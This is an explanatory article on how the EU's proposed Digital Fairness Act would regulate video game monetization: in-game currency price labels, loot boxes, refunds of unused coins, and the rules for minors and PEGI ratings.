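# Video game monetization and in-game currencies under the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

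## How games earn money from players, and what the Commission has proposed

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), a regulation on unfair commercial practices. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), the EU's 2005 law against misleading and aggressive selling, and add rules for digital products. Some of the most specific new rules are for video games, which would have to show what their in-game currencies are worth in real money. Companies could no longer sell loot boxes or paid advantages to anyone under 18. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can still amend the proposal.

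### From real money to gems to items

A free-to-play game costs nothing to download and makes its money from purchases inside the game. Most players never buy anything. Ilkka Paananen, chief executive of the Finnish mobile studio Supercell, says around 95% of its monthly players play for free, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Supercell and King bosses warn EU's Digital Fairness Act could hurt players* (2026). That figure doesn't show how much the other 5% spend. Unlike a boxed game with a single price, an in-game shop doesn't limit how much a customer can spend, so a studio that depends on a small paying minority has a strong incentive to design games that offer that minority more to buy.

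The European Games Developer Federation (EGDF), a trade body, writes in *Commission’s Consumer Protection Plans Threaten the Games Industry* that in-game currencies play "a central role" in free-to-play mobile games, and that those games are the foundation of the European mobile industry's success. Todd Green, president of the mobile publisher King, counts more than 1,000 dedicated mobile studios in Europe. Both argue against regulation and have an interest in making the stakes look high, but their account of where the money comes from is close to that of the consumer authorities, who object to the model.

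Many games price items in their own currency (V-Bucks in *Fortnite*, gems or coins elsewhere), which players buy in packs with real money. Suppose a game sells 500 gems for €5 and 1,200 gems for €10, so the large pack contains 200 more gems than two small packs for the same price. A sword costs 600 gems, which matches neither pack. A player who starts with no gems must spend €10 to get it, and will have 400 gems left over after buying two small packs or 600 after buying one large pack.

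The sword has then cost €6 at the small pack's rate, €5 at the large pack's rate, or €10 if one counts everything the player paid. A player with 400 gems left is 200 short of a second sword, and so has a reason to buy more. *Video games. Will the European Commission ban virtual currencies?* (Servant Volquin, 2026) lists the bundling of currencies and the transparency of actual prices among the targets of the EU's consumer authorities, which work together on cross-border cases through the Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) Network.

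A bundle is a package sold at a single price, containing either an amount of currency or currency together with items. *The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act*, which the law firm Freshfields wrote before the Commission published its text, says bundling is popular with players and developers and warns that restrictions could narrow consumers' choice. Paananen objects that "any euro figure is a guess" because players buy currency at different prices, through bundles and offers. The sword example shows that he has a point, but also why a player might want somebody to settle on a figure. The proposal contains a method for doing so.

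Games also give out currency as a reward for playing. This earned currency may buy the same things as paid currency, or the game may reserve its best items for people who pay. The distinction matters because the proposal's price rule covers items priced in currency that players buy. Some games give away small amounts of their paid currency, so one balance holds both bought and earned units.

### Paying for chance, time or advantage

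Players can spend in-game currency on several kinds of purchase. The least contentious are cosmetic purchases, such as a costume that changes how a character looks without affecting competition between players. Pay-to-win purchases give the buyer an advantage over others, such as a stronger weapon. Pay-to-progress purchases get the buyer past an obstacle or a wait. REVERA's *Digital Fairness Act (DFA)* describes a common example, the energy system, in which each action uses up a limited stock of energy that refills slowly, at a rate the studio sets, or at once for a payment. The Scottish Games Network's *The EU Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says the proposal targets purchases of this sort where the difficulty is artificial. It adds that the legal text defines its terms poorly, which worries studios whose games have always had obstacles in them.

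A battle pass offers a series of rewards that players unlock by playing during a season, which usually lasts some weeks or months. Everyone can earn the basic rewards, and those who pay also get a second, better set. Buyers can normally see in advance what each step holds, so chance plays no part. They are under pressure to play enough before the season ends, because otherwise they lose part of what the pass offered. Whether a given pass counts as pay-to-progress would presumably depend on its contents. A pass that offers only costumes is hard to classify that way, while one that speeds up a player's advance is much easier. Green raises this sort of doubt when he complains that companies "will struggle to determine" whether ordinary progression mechanics fall within the rules.

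A player pays for a loot box before knowing what is inside. *What is the Digital Fairness Act?* defines loot boxes as virtual items with "uncertainty-based rewards" that encourage repeated purchases. Prize wheels and card packs look different but work the same way. In its text, the Commission groups them all as "paid-for variable reward systems" or, more plainly, paid random rewards.

The football game *EA Sports FC* combines several of these devices in its Ultimate Team mode. Players build a squad from cards, each of which represents a real footballer with ratings for speed, shooting and other skills. The cards come in packs with random contents, which players can buy with coins earned by playing or with FC Points, which cost real money. Good cards make a squad stronger in online matches against other players' squads. A single purchase can therefore involve a paid currency, a random reward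 and an advantage over opponents, and the proposal has a separate rule for each. *EA Sports FC* is itself a paid game, so free-to-play methods have long since spread beyond free games.

### How the proposal came about

The UCPD covers nearly everything that businesses sell to consumers, including games. It was written for a market without in-app purchases, as the European Commission acknowledges in the memorandum that opens its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). On 3 October 2024 the Commission published a Fitness Check, an evaluation of whether existing law still works, which covered the UCPD, the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 and the 1993 directive on unfair contract terms over the years 2017 to 2023. The Commission concluded that the three directives remained relevant and necessary but left gaps and legal uncertainties that significantly affected consumers and businesses.

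The Commission then consulted the public, opening a questionnaire and a separate call for evidence on 17 July 2025 (*Commission launches open consultation on the forthcoming Digital Fairness Act*, 2025). According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the questionnaire asked whether items offered for paid currency should also carry a price in euros, whether loot boxes and card packs should come with clearer odds, and whether consumers should be able to switch such features off. It also asked about switches for pay-to-win features and prohibitions for minors, according to PocketGamer.biz's *The Digital Fairness Act consultation but for actual human beings*. Most of the game rules of November 2026 cover topics raised in those questions.

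More than 3,300 people and organisations answered the questionnaire, and the call for evidence drew over 4,300 submissions, according to Ewa Lejman of the law firm WH Partners. About 70% of respondents wanted new binding rules on features such as in-game spending. Large companies and industry groups mostly argued that existing law already set high standards, while consumer groups and public authorities wanted stricter rules. Lejman interpreted the results as a call for tougher scrutiny but not for outright bans. The Commission has since gone further on minors than her interpretation suggested.

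The 70% figure describes people who chose to answer and felt strongly enough to fill in a long form, and many of them played games. The wiki article *Digital Fairness Act* reports around 3,000 responses in the first two weeks, predominantly from gamers. That would leave hardly any of Lejman's total for the remaining months, so the early count may well include submissions to the call for evidence. Many of these gamers responded because they wanted a law to stop publishers from "killing" games that people had already bought, so the turnout is weaker evidence about loot boxes than its size suggests. In June 2026 the Commission rejected a binding duty to preserve games, according to Petrov's *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (2026), and preservation is not among the proposal's headline measures.

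Parliament had been pressing for a law since before the Fitness Check. It cannot table EU legislation itself and instead passes resolutions that ask the Commission to act. The Commission's memorandum cites three:

- 12 December 2023, on the addictive design of online services
- 8 May 2025, on old challenges and new commercial practices in the internal market
- 26 November 2025, on the protection of minors online

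According to the memorandum, they called between them for legislation on loot boxes, in-app currencies, targeted advertising, influencer marketing, addictive design and dark patterns (interfaces that trick or steer people into choices they would not otherwise make). In the Council's conclusions of 26 February 2026, the governments recognised a more general need to address "existing regulatory gaps" in consumer law.

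### What the Commission published on 11 November 2026

The Commission proposed the DFA alongside two connected measures. One is a directive to simplify consumer rules, which would mainly amend the Consumer Rights Directive and reduce paperwork for traders. The other is a new regulation on consumer protection cooperation, which would change how authorities pursue companies across borders. The fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover that many first-day reports mentioned are part of this regulation (Benton, 2026, *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*).

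The DFA would be a regulation, so it would apply directly, in the same words, in all 27 member states. The UCPD is a directive, which sets a result that each member state must reach through its own national law. A player in Poland who complains about a shop's practices today therefore relies on Polish law, and a player in Spain relies on Spanish law. A regulation would add less uniformity than this suggests, because the UCPD already forbids member states from being stricter or laxer than its common standard in most fields. National authorities and courts still interpret that standard differently, however, and the Fitness Check identified those differences as a cause of fragmentation and legal uncertainty.

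Enforcement better explains the switch. The Commission wants to investigate some of the largest cross-border cases itself, and it can only enforce rules that apply directly. Its memorandum mentions this after harmonisation, as a legal precondition, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls it the more important reason. The blog's ranking is persuasive because harmonisation alone would hardly justify rewriting a directive that the Commission's own evaluation had found relevant and necessary.

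The proposal keeps the substance of the UCPD, including its general ban on unfair practices and its list of practices that are always unfair. It adds a chapter of nearly twenty new obligations, and breaching any of them would count as unfair in itself. For games, this could matter as much as the content of the rules. Under the UCPD, an authority that objects to a price given only in gems has to argue that the missing information misleads an average consumer into a purchase they would not otherwise have made. Under the proposal, the authority would only have to show that the real-money value was missing.

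The proposed law covers much more than games. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, call its name a misnomer that understates its scope, and the full title refers to the "offline and digital single market". The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, which is the most widely repeated number about the proposal. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) points out in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that this sum includes the value of lost time. The estimate covers everything from subscriptions to influencers and does not measure what players would save.

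Several of the general rules would still apply to games. REVERA gives the example of a pop-up that offers a character set for €9.99 "instead of" €49.99, although nobody ever paid the higher price, with a countdown that restarts at each login. The proposal's ban on dark patterns is aimed at such tricks, in games as well as in shops. Online subscriptions would have to be as easy to cancel as to sign up for, a rule Petrov expects to cover Game Pass and PlayStation Plus.

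### The game rules in outline

The game-specific rules include one set for all players and a stricter set for minors. The stricter set would apply if a game is directed at minors or if the company knows with reasonable certainty that a player is a minor. Virtual currencies would be switched off by default for minors, but a parent could switch them on. Short reports tend to leave out such conditions. For example, a caption in Bergt (2026), *EU-Kommission stellt Digitalgesetz vor*, a first-day report in the German newspaper taz, says only that virtual currencies must be deactivated for minors. Adults would keep access to loot boxes. Before the proposal was published, Freshfields had thought a complete ban possible, with parental consent for minors as a milder alternative, but the Commission chose neither.

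First-day accounts of the proposal agree on most points. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, and Mobilegamer.biz both report the real-money values, the option to turn off loot boxes and the bans for minors. Only Petrov adds that games would have to list the types of item a loot box can contain. The accounts differ on who could turn off features that encourage compulsive play, such as streaks that reward daily visits. Petrov and Stanciuc describe this as a right for adults, while Mobilegamer.biz describes it as a right for all players.

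| Feature | All players | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Paid in-game currency | Games show the real-money value of items priced in it | Off by default; a parent or guardian can approve it |
| Paid random rewards (loot boxes, card packs, prize wheels) | Games show the odds and offer an off switch | No sale |
| Pay-to-win and pay-to-progress purchases | No specific rule reported | No sale |
| Features that encourage compulsive play | Off switch, for adults at least | Off switch, according to Mobilegamer.biz |

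## Real-money prices for items sold in in-game currency

Article 14 of the proposal contains the price rule. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's summary, games would have to show an item's real-money value "or estimated value". Allowing an estimate matters because many items, such as the 600-gem sword, have no single price in euros.

### Which items need a price, and how to work it out

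The rule covers every item sold for a currency that players can buy, whether a costume or a weapon, but not items sold for a currency they can only earn. Petrov adds that the price must appear in the currency the player used to buy the coins, so a player in Warsaw who pays in złoty would see the price in złoty.

Petrov also reports that the rule excludes loyalty points. The term usually means points that a business gives customers as a reward for spending, as airlines do. They are presumably excluded because they have no purchase price to convert. The exclusion could let studios avoid the rule. A studio might give players 500 points with every €10 pack of coins and sell its best costumes only for points. Players would then pay to get the points, but the costumes would carry no price in money. Whether this would be allowed depends largely on how narrowly the final text defines loyalty points.

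For everything else, Petrov describes two steps:

1. Where an item has a direct value in money, the game shows that. The clearest case would be a costume that the shop also sells for euros.
2. Where it has none, the game calculates one from the full amount the player paid for the currency, leaving out bulk bonuses and promotions.

Only Petrov gives this method, but it closely resembles one that the EU's consumer authorities had already recommended. In *The Consumer Protection Cooperation Network's Key Principles on In-game Virtual Currencies* (2025), they asked games to show what a player would have to pay for the required amount of currency "without applying quantity discounts or other promotional offers".

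### A pack with bonus coins

If a pack costs P and contains N ordinary coins, an item that costs c coins has a real-money price of c × P / N, regardless of any bonus coins in the pack. For example, suppose a shop sells 4,000 coins plus 1,000 bonus coins for €40. Each ordinary coin costs 1 cent, so a helmet that costs 1,000 coins has a price of €10. Including the bonus coins would give 0.8 cents a coin and a price of €8.

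The label would therefore show €10. The €8 price is available only to a player who has first spent €40, so somebody who wants only one helmet can't get it for that price. For players who buy the big pack and use all of it, the label is €2 too high. Overstating the price is less harmful than understating it, because it doesn't lead anyone to buy an item that costs more than they expected.

A studio might try to get around this by dropping the word "bonus" and selling 5,000 coins for €40. If the same shop sells 1,000 coins for €10, the large pack still includes a bulk discount, and the price shown for the 1,000-coin helmet should stay at €10. If the shop sells only the large pack, there is no other price to measure a discount against, and the helmet's price would naturally be €8. The studio could then lower every euro price shown in its shop by withdrawing the small packs, and players would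 have to spend at least €40 to buy any coins.

### A pack that doesn't fit the price

In the second example, a sword costs 600 coins and the shop sells only one pack, 500 coins for €5, with no bonus coins. Each coin costs 1 cent, so the label shows €6. But a player who starts with no coins has to spend €10 on two packs, and has 400 coins left over after buying the sword.

One could argue that the label ought to show €10, since that is what this player has to pay. But the figure would then change with each player's balance. Somebody who already has 100 coins needs only one more pack and pays €5. The €6 is a rate, and a player's actual payments catch up with it only after several purchases:

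| Swords bought | Sum of the labels | Money paid | Coins left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €6 | €10 | 400 |
| 2 | €12 | €15 | 300 |
| 3 | €18 | €20 | 200 |
| 4 | €24 | €25 | 100 |
| 5 | €30 | €30 | 0 |

Players pay the labelled price per sword only if they buy swords in multiples of five, because any other number leaves them with coins they have paid for but not used.

A price label doesn't stop games from selling currency only in packs that don't match item prices, and neither Petrov nor EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports any rule on pack sizes in Article 14. Under the authorities' principles, games should avoid this practice and let players choose the exact amount they buy. A player could then buy 600 coins for €6 and pay the labelled price even on a first purchase.

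Authorities could still object to mismatched packs under the DFA. The CPC Network based its objection on the UCPD's general ban on unfair practices and its rules on aggressive selling, which the proposal would carry over. Article 10, the new ban on manipulative interfaces, also covers designs likely to "materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers". In either case, an authority would have to show that a particular shop distorts what players do, which it would not have to show for a missing price label.

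### Earned coins, cheap coins and second currencies

The most common complication is that players can earn coins by playing. A player who has earned 1,000 coins can get a helmet marked €10 without paying anything. PocketGamer.biz uses such cases to argue that items often have no real-world price, because a currency's value depends on context, and that labels would be hard to implement and useless to players. The CPC Network answers that how a player got the coins doesn't change the item's price. Similarly, a concert ticket won in a raffle still has a price, and few people would find it misleading to print that price on the ticket.

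That answer works well for a currency that players mostly buy, but less well for one they mostly earn. If a typical player has earned 900 of the 1,000 coins needed for a helmet, the label shows €10 even though the remaining coins would cost €1, assuming the shop sold coins in such small amounts. Players can then use the label to compare the helmet's value with that of other items, but it gives them little idea of what they will pay. A studio might even welcome the label, since it could advertise "a €10 helmet for free" to encourage people to play more.

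A related problem is that the price per gem can vary between packs. In the earlier gem shop example, 500 gems cost €5 and 1,200 cost €10. A player who has bought one of each has 1,700 gems for €15, so the 600-gem sword has cost that player about €5.29. Petrov's phrase about the full amount "the player paid" could suggest a personal calculation like this, which would give each player a different label. But the exclusion of bonuses and promotions suggests one list price for everybody, and the principles expressly call for "an objective reference". On that reading, Supercell's complaint that any euro figure is a guess is much weaker, because the label wouldn't be meant to show what any particular player had paid.

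A list price still needs a base rate, and the discount rule doesn't always identify one. A shop that illustrates the CPC Network's principles sells 20 diamonds for €0.29, 1,500 for €17.99 and 3,000 for €44.99. An item that costs 750 diamonds comes to €10.88 at the first rate, €9.00 at the second and €11.25 at the third. The largest pack costs the most per diamond, so a studio can't assume that larger packs are discounted. The smallest pack's rate would be a sensible standard because it is closest to what players pay if they buy no more diamonds than they need.

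A law that requires real-money prices for items sold in in-game currency has to specify which currency pack sets the exchange rate. A story published by BEUC, the umbrella group of Europe's consumer organisations, illustrates the problem. In *Life inside a video game* (Lo and Mora, 2026), a merchant sells 45 gold coins for €5 or 120 for €10, and a suit of armour costs 130 coins. The player pays €15 for 165 coins and has 35 left after buying the armour. The story values the armour at €13, but 130 coins cost €14.44 at the small pack's rate and €10.83 at the large pack's. Lo and Mora seem to have used a rate of ten coins to the euro, which the merchant doesn't offer.

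The player then wants a sword that costs 105 gold coins and 2,500 silver coins. One gold coin buys 100 silver, so the sword costs 130 gold in total. The player has only 35 gold coins and pays €10 for 120 more. The player has now spent €25 on two purchases, which is €5 over budget, and has 25 gold coins left after buying the sword.

Players can also earn silver by beating monsters, so a studio might claim that silver isn't a paid currency and that items sold for it need no real-money price. The principles, however, cover any currency that players can buy "directly or indirectly via another in-game virtual currency". They also advise against mixing several currencies or requiring several exchanges. Published accounts of Article 14 don't mention currencies bought with other currencies. A court could well treat silver as a paid currency, since players can buy it with real money in two steps,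 but Parliament and the Council could settle the matter by adding a few words to the article.

### The authorities' principles and the Star Stable case

The rule originated in an official warning that BEUC and 22 consumer organisations from 17 countries sent to the CPC Network on 12 September 2024. The warning concerned seven large companies, including Electronic Arts, Epic Games, Roblox and Supercell (BEUC's *CPC external alert about unfair commercial practices in the video games sector* (2024)). According to GamesMarket, the network developed its principles in response to BEUC's concerns. The Dutch and Norwegian consumer authorities led the drafting, as the European Commission (2025) noted when it invited companies to discuss the principles.

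The network published the principles on 21 March 2025, in connection with a case against Star Stable Entertainment, the Swedish company behind an online horse game. Servant Volquin reproduces the currency packs to which the authorities objected. The packs didn't match the prices of items in the game, so players had to buy more currency than they needed. TweakTown's *EU regulators file enforcement action against predatory video game currencies* lists two further objections. The company didn't explain clearly, and in a way suited to children, how players buy and use its currency, which led players to spend more than they intended. It also failed to ensure that influencers promoting the game disclosed that they were advertising. The authorities gave Star Stable a month to reply and offer remedies.

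The first three of the seven principles deal with prices, currency chains and pack sizes. The others cover information before a purchase, the right to withdraw from it, fair contract terms and vulnerable players. The last two also affect prices. Principle 6 warns studios against terms that let them change a currency's value unilaterally, since a player who holds 1,000 coins loses money if a helmet's price rises to 2,000. Principle 7 suggests that players who spend excessive amounts ("whales") may be vulnerable consumers, and that authorities should judge games that depend on them by a stricter standard.

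All this interprets existing law. According to its footnotes, the document doesn't bind national authorities or the Commission, and following it doesn't guarantee compliance. The industry rejected it within a day. *Joint statement from European Games Developer Federation and Video Games Europe* (2025) objected to "new legal theories and misguided interpretations" of consumer law.

On 30 September 2026, the CPC Network reported that many game companies had made no substantive changes, and it opened coordinated actions over in-game currencies. *European Consumer Protection Agencies Take Action Game Companies With Ingame Purchases* (Wagner, 2026) lists nine targets: Activision Blizzard King, Crytek, InnoGames, Mojang, Plarium, PLR, Riot, Supercell and Ubisoft. Eighteen months of voluntary guidance had achieved little, which is a fair argument for writing the price rule into law.

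Freshfields had expected the DFA to duplicate the principles. Judging by the published accounts, it would do so only in part:

| | CPC Network's principles | Article 14, according to published accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Non-binding reading of existing law | Binding; any breach would be unfair in itself |
| Real-money price on items | Yes | Yes |
| Bulk discounts and promotions | Don't count | Don't count, according to Petrov |
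| Chains of currencies | Studios should avoid them | No rule reported |
| Pack sizes | Players should be able to choose the amount | No rule reported |
| Refund of unused currency | Within 14 days | No rule reported |

### Getting money back for unused coins

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive gives people who buy something online 14 days to withdraw from the purchase without giving a reason. Buyers of digital content, such as a film or a downloaded game, lose this right if they agree to immediate access and acknowledge the loss, and the seller confirms this. According to Servant Volquin, game shops commonly require this waiver when players buy currency, so players can't return even unspent coins.

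The CPC Network considers this unlawful. It argues that the exception doesn't apply because currency is a "digital representation of value" used to pay for content, not digital content itself. Within the 14 days, a player could return any currency left unused after a purchase.

Refunding unused coins would solve the pack-size problem for the player with the 600-coin sword. The player pays €10, returns 400 coins for €4 and has spent €6, exactly the price on the label. The principles don't say how to calculate the refund when a pack includes bonus coins. A player who buys the €40 pack, spends 1,000 of its 5,000 coins on the helmet and returns the rest might get back four fifths of the money, or €32. The helmet has then cost €8, the bulk price, although the player bought only one. If the studio may instead treat the 1,000 bonus coins as a gift that lapses on return, it refunds €30 for the 3,000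 remaining ordinary coins, and the helmet costs the full €10. Servant Volquin expects refunds to make large packs much less attractive to publishers, who offer the better rate to sell more coins at once.

The industry disputes the legal basis. Mobilegamer.biz's *Video Games Europe hits back at EU watchdog* (2026) reports that the two trade bodies reject the comparison of in-game currency with digital representations of value such as cryptocurrency, and rely on a European Court of Justice ruling about the currency of the online game *RuneScape*. They say they have been asking the authorities for the legal basis since spring 2025 without an answer. (The principles themselves exclude cryptocurrencies, so the phrase "representation of value" needn't imply that coins resemble them.)

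The trade bodies have nonetheless offered six commitments, on condition that the authorities resolve the legal uncertainty. These include clearer pricing in real money and refunds of wholly unused bundles within 48 hours, even where the player has waived the right to withdraw. The refunds would help a child who bought a pack by accident and a parent who noticed quickly, but not the player in the sword example, who has used up the first pack and spent 100 coins from the second.

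The Commission's package doesn't appear to settle the dispute. Article 14 covers prices, and the right of withdrawal would stay in the Consumer Rights Directive. The simplification directive would amend that law, but according to the Commission's memorandum, it wouldn't lower consumer protection. Petrov's account of the game rules includes no change to refunds. Servant Volquin had hoped that the DFA would finally classify in-game currency. Unless Parliament or the Council adds a definition that classifies it, the question will probably go to the courts.

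### Whether players spend more in coins than in euros

The case for a price label depends partly on psychology. The CPC Network's principles state as fact, without citing a study, that in-game currency "psychologically disconnects" spending from real money for all players and leads them, especially children, to spend more. Video Games Europe's *Statement on In-Game Currencies* (2024) takes the opposite view just as firmly, describing the purchase of currencies as "well understood by players".

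The authorities' claim has two parts, which need different evidence. One part, that in-game currency makes prices harder to read, hardly needs an experiment. To find the euro price of Lo and Mora's sword, a player has to convert silver into gold, add the two amounts, choose between two exchange rates and subtract the coins left over from the armour, and few people will do that in the middle of a game.

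Pricing items in coins could raise or lower players' spending. A player who forgets that 1,000 coins are worth €10 may spend them freely, while another may see a four-digit price and think the item is expensive. The cleanest test would be to offer the same items to two randomly chosen groups of players, one with prices in coins and the other with prices in euros, and compare what they spend. Comparing games that have a currency with games that don't would be much less informative, because the games differ in many other ways. Studios could run the randomized test in their own shops, and they have the purchase records needed to measure the result.

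The EGDF fears that significant changes to how in-game currencies work would "seriously weaken" the performance of Europe's mobile games industry. This may be a sign that players don't fully understand what they are paying, because if they did, real-money price labels should cost studios little beyond the work of adding them. The evidence is weak, though, because the federation also had in mind the authorities' stricter demands, and refunds or exact-amount purchases would cost money however well players understood the prices.

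Players can be left with unused coins even when they understand the price. In the second example, a player who knows that the sword is worth €6 still pays €10. A rule on pack sizes or a right to a refund would save that player €4, while better information would save nothing unless it persuaded the player not to buy. The reported version of Article 14 therefore addresses unclear prices, the part of the problem for which the authorities have given the least evidence of extra spending. It leaves leftover coins to the general rules, although the extra spending they cause can be verified by simple arithmetic.

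### Whether to ban paid currencies altogether

BEUC (2026) went further in a checklist for the DFA, asking the EU to "ban premium virtual currencies", meaning those that players buy. It also asked for a clear statement that consumer law, including the rules on real-currency prices and the 14-day right of withdrawal, covers all in-app purchases. Items would then cost €6 or €10, and the questions about bonus coins, base rates, silver and leftovers would no longer arise.

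According to Servant Volquin, BEUC mainly argues that players can't calculate an item's price when they need several packs and the exchange rate depends on the size of each pack. The leftover coins then push them to buy again. If every item must show its price in euros, there is arguably much less legitimate reason to use an in-game currency instead of letting players pay in euros.

The industry's best answer is that in-game currency keeps real money out of the game. In an open letter, the Dutch Games Association (2026) compares coins to the tokens or ride tickets of an amusement park. It says the CPC Network had accepted this separation of money and play since 2013, to the benefit of players and parents, but reversed its position when it began to treat every use of a coin as a purchase. The association also warns of lost jobs and new opportunities for money laundering. A game in which players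 constantly spend and win small amounts of the same currency would indeed be tiresome if each use came with the formalities of an online contract.

The amusement park comparison is less helpful to the industry when applied to currency packs. A visitor can normally see what a token costs. If the park sold tokens only in fives and the best ride took six, parents would complain, and the arrangement would be hard to defend as a way to protect the park's atmosphere. Servant Volquin points out that telecoms top-ups, laundromats and cashless festivals also leave customers with awkward remainders. This is true, but it is better evidence that the practice is common than that it is fair.

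Video Games Europe and EGDF's *Transparent and Fair Purchases of In-Game Content* argues that in-game purchases fund free games and years of updates to existing ones, often at small independent studios. This is a good argument against banning in-game purchases, but BEUC isn't proposing a ban here. A studio could still sell a €6 sword for €6. It would lose the income from leftover coins, any extra spending that the currency encourages, and a convenient way to let players earn part of a price and pay the rest. Losing that option would also be bad for players who don't pay, since they often get the better items with currency that can be either earned or bought.

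A ban would also have to withstand a legal challenge. Servant Volquin considers that even a ban on bundling could conflict with the freedom to set prices, which follows from the freedom to conduct a business in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Any restriction of that freedom has to be suitable, necessary and proportionate. A court would ask whether a milder rule could achieve the same aim, and the authorities have already written one, under which players could see the price and buy exactly the number of coins they needed. That would resolve most of BEUC's complaints about the arithmetic without banning the coins. The Commission has taken up the visible price but, so far as the published accounts show, not the option to buy an exact amount.

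## When the rules for minors apply

Price labels would be the same for customers of all ages, but the stricter game rules, which restrict paid currencies and ban loot boxes and paid advantages, would protect only minors. Companies that sell online rarely see their customers, so the law has to specify when they must treat a customer as a minor.

### One trigger for the game, another for the player

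According to Petrov, the stricter rules would apply if a game is directed at minors or if the company knows with reasonable certainty that a player is under 18. Star Stable's horse game would presumably meet the first condition whoever was playing. A shooter made for adults wouldn't, but its publisher would still have duties towards a player it knew was 15.

Accounts of the knowledge trigger differ. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's summary of Article 14, the currency rule, refers to products "directed at or known to be used by minors", so the test is whether minors are known to use the game. The publisher of any popular game knows that some minors play it, so nearly every big game would meet this version of the trigger, and the audience trigger would cover few additional games. Petrov's wording requires knowledge about a particular player.

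Petrov's version is more likely, at least for loot boxes and paid advantages. A draft leaked the day before publication supports it. In that draft, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *EU's draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes* (2026), the duties began when a company was "aware with reasonable certainty" that a player was under 18. The blog itself describes Articles 12 and 13, on personalised advertising and pricing, as depending on what the trader knows about the individual consumer. Article 14 may still be worded differently. A wider trigger would do less damage there, because a parent can switch the currency back on. Even under the blog's wording, the currency would be switched off only for minors, so the publisher would still need some idea of which players were minors.

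### What reasonable certainty requires

The phrase comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, which uses it in its ban on profiling-based advertising to minors. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, recommended extending that ban to all online traders and keeping the same test. The Commission did this in Article 12 and, according to Petrov, also applied the test to games.

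Reasonable certainty has to mean more than a suspicion. A birth date in the player's account would probably be enough, as would a child account set up by a parent on a console, or an email from a mother asking customer support to refund her 12-year-old's purchases. A high voice in the game's chat or a habit of logging in when school ends probably wouldn't be enough. Authorities and courts would have to decide the cases in between, such as a player who has given one birth date to the game and another to the console.

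Petrov lists age ratings, account data and marketing as possible evidence of who a game targets, and adds that companies wouldn't need extra personal data. For example, a studio wouldn't have to ask for passports or scan faces to find out whether it had under-age customers. The blog reports a similar clause in Articles 12 and 13, and concludes that this clause and the certainty threshold make those two bans narrower than the headlines suggest.

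In EU data protection law, "processing" includes any use of data that a company already holds. A studio with two years of chat logs could therefore argue that searching them for signs that a player is a child would be additional processing, which the clause does not require. It could hardly make that argument about a birth date it asked for at registration.

A test based on knowledge also gives companies a reason to avoid learning players' ages. Article 29 might help, since Sibony and colleagues describe it as a ban on any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new chapter. It would plausibly cover an age screen with 1990 already filled in as the birth year, or a message inviting a 14-year-old who can't buy a loot box to "correct" the birth date. A studio that stops asking for birth dates is a harder case, because the law wouldn't oblige it to collect them.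 If children are the game's obvious audience, the rules still apply through the audience trigger, which doesn't depend on knowing anyone's age.

### Whether every game below PEGI 18 is directed at minors

PEGI, the games industry's European rating system, labels each game with the youngest age for which it is suitable: 3, 7, 12, 16 or 18. Petrov reports that Video Games Europe and the EGDF say the proposal would in practice treat every game with a label below 18 as directed at children. The Scottish Games Network states this as a fact about the draft and calls it a trap because studios would have to either remove standard commercial features for everyone or lock under-18s out of games that suit their age.

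The network is right in its main argument that a rating shows who can safely play a game, not whom the studio made it for. A chess program or a crossword collection would normally get a PEGI 3 label, but few people would say that either targets three-year-olds.

As Petrov reports it, though, the text treats a rating as evidence but not as decisive. A publisher could respond with its marketing plans or the ages in its players' accounts. The leaked draft gives the industry more support. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law, indicate that a game could count as aimed at minors if it has an age rating suitable for under-18s. That covers every label except 18, since a PEGI 16 game is suitable for players of 16 and 17. But "could" leaves room for a different conclusion, and recitals help interpret a law's articles without creating duties themselves.

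The same recitals treated minors as a significant part of a game's audience if they made up at least 25% of it. Petrov's account of the published text doesn't mention this threshold. If the published text keeps it, the publisher of a puzzle game with 5% minors could use it as a defence, while a PEGI 18 shooter with 30% could fall under the rules for minors despite its label.

Age ratings are better evidence that a game isn't directed at minors than that it is. Suppose 100 games are on sale, 80 of them have a label below 18, and studios made 20 games for children, all of them among those 80. The chance that a given game is for children is 20% before its label is known. A label below 18 would raise that chance only to 25% (20 out of 80), while a PEGI 18 label would lower it to 0%.

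So the industry overstates what the text requires, but it may well be right about how publishers would behave. If a studio has a PEGI 12 game, its lawyer can't promise that an authority will accept the marketing plans as an answer, and the studio could face large fines if it doesn't. Many studios would follow the strict reading to be safe. Parliament and the Council could remove most of this doubt by adding one sentence saying that a rating alone is never enough to make the rules for minors apply. The Scottish Games Network expects the treatment of PEGI ratings to be one of the crucial points in Parliament.

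### How card packs would affect their own legality

Since June 2026, Petrov writes, PEGI has given games that sell paid random items a label of 16 or higher. This is why *EA Sports FC* moved up from PEGI 3, although football had become no more violent. If a label below 18 is enough to make a game directed at minors, the new criteria lead in a circle:

1. A football game sells card packs, so PEGI gives it a 16.
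2. A 16 means that some minors may play, so the game counts as directed at minors.
3. A game directed at minors can't sell card packs, so the publisher removes them.
4. Without the packs the label may drop back to 3, but the game still counts as directed at minors, so the packs can't return.

Petrov concludes that, on this reading, a publisher would in practice need a PEGI 18 rating to sell card packs, and even then couldn't sell them to anyone it knew was under 18. It is also unclear how a football game would get an 18, because PEGI assigns labels by its own criteria and publishers can't choose them.

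Applying a ban on selling loot boxes to minors to games rated PEGI 16 is awkward but not contradictory, because any such ban will affect the games that minors play. A parent of a ten-year-old would take the 16 as a warning to keep the child away from the card packs, while an authority would take it as a sign that the game is meant for minors. PEGI also accepts that 16- and 17-year-olds may play games with paid random items, whereas the Commission doesn't want anyone under 18 to buy those items.

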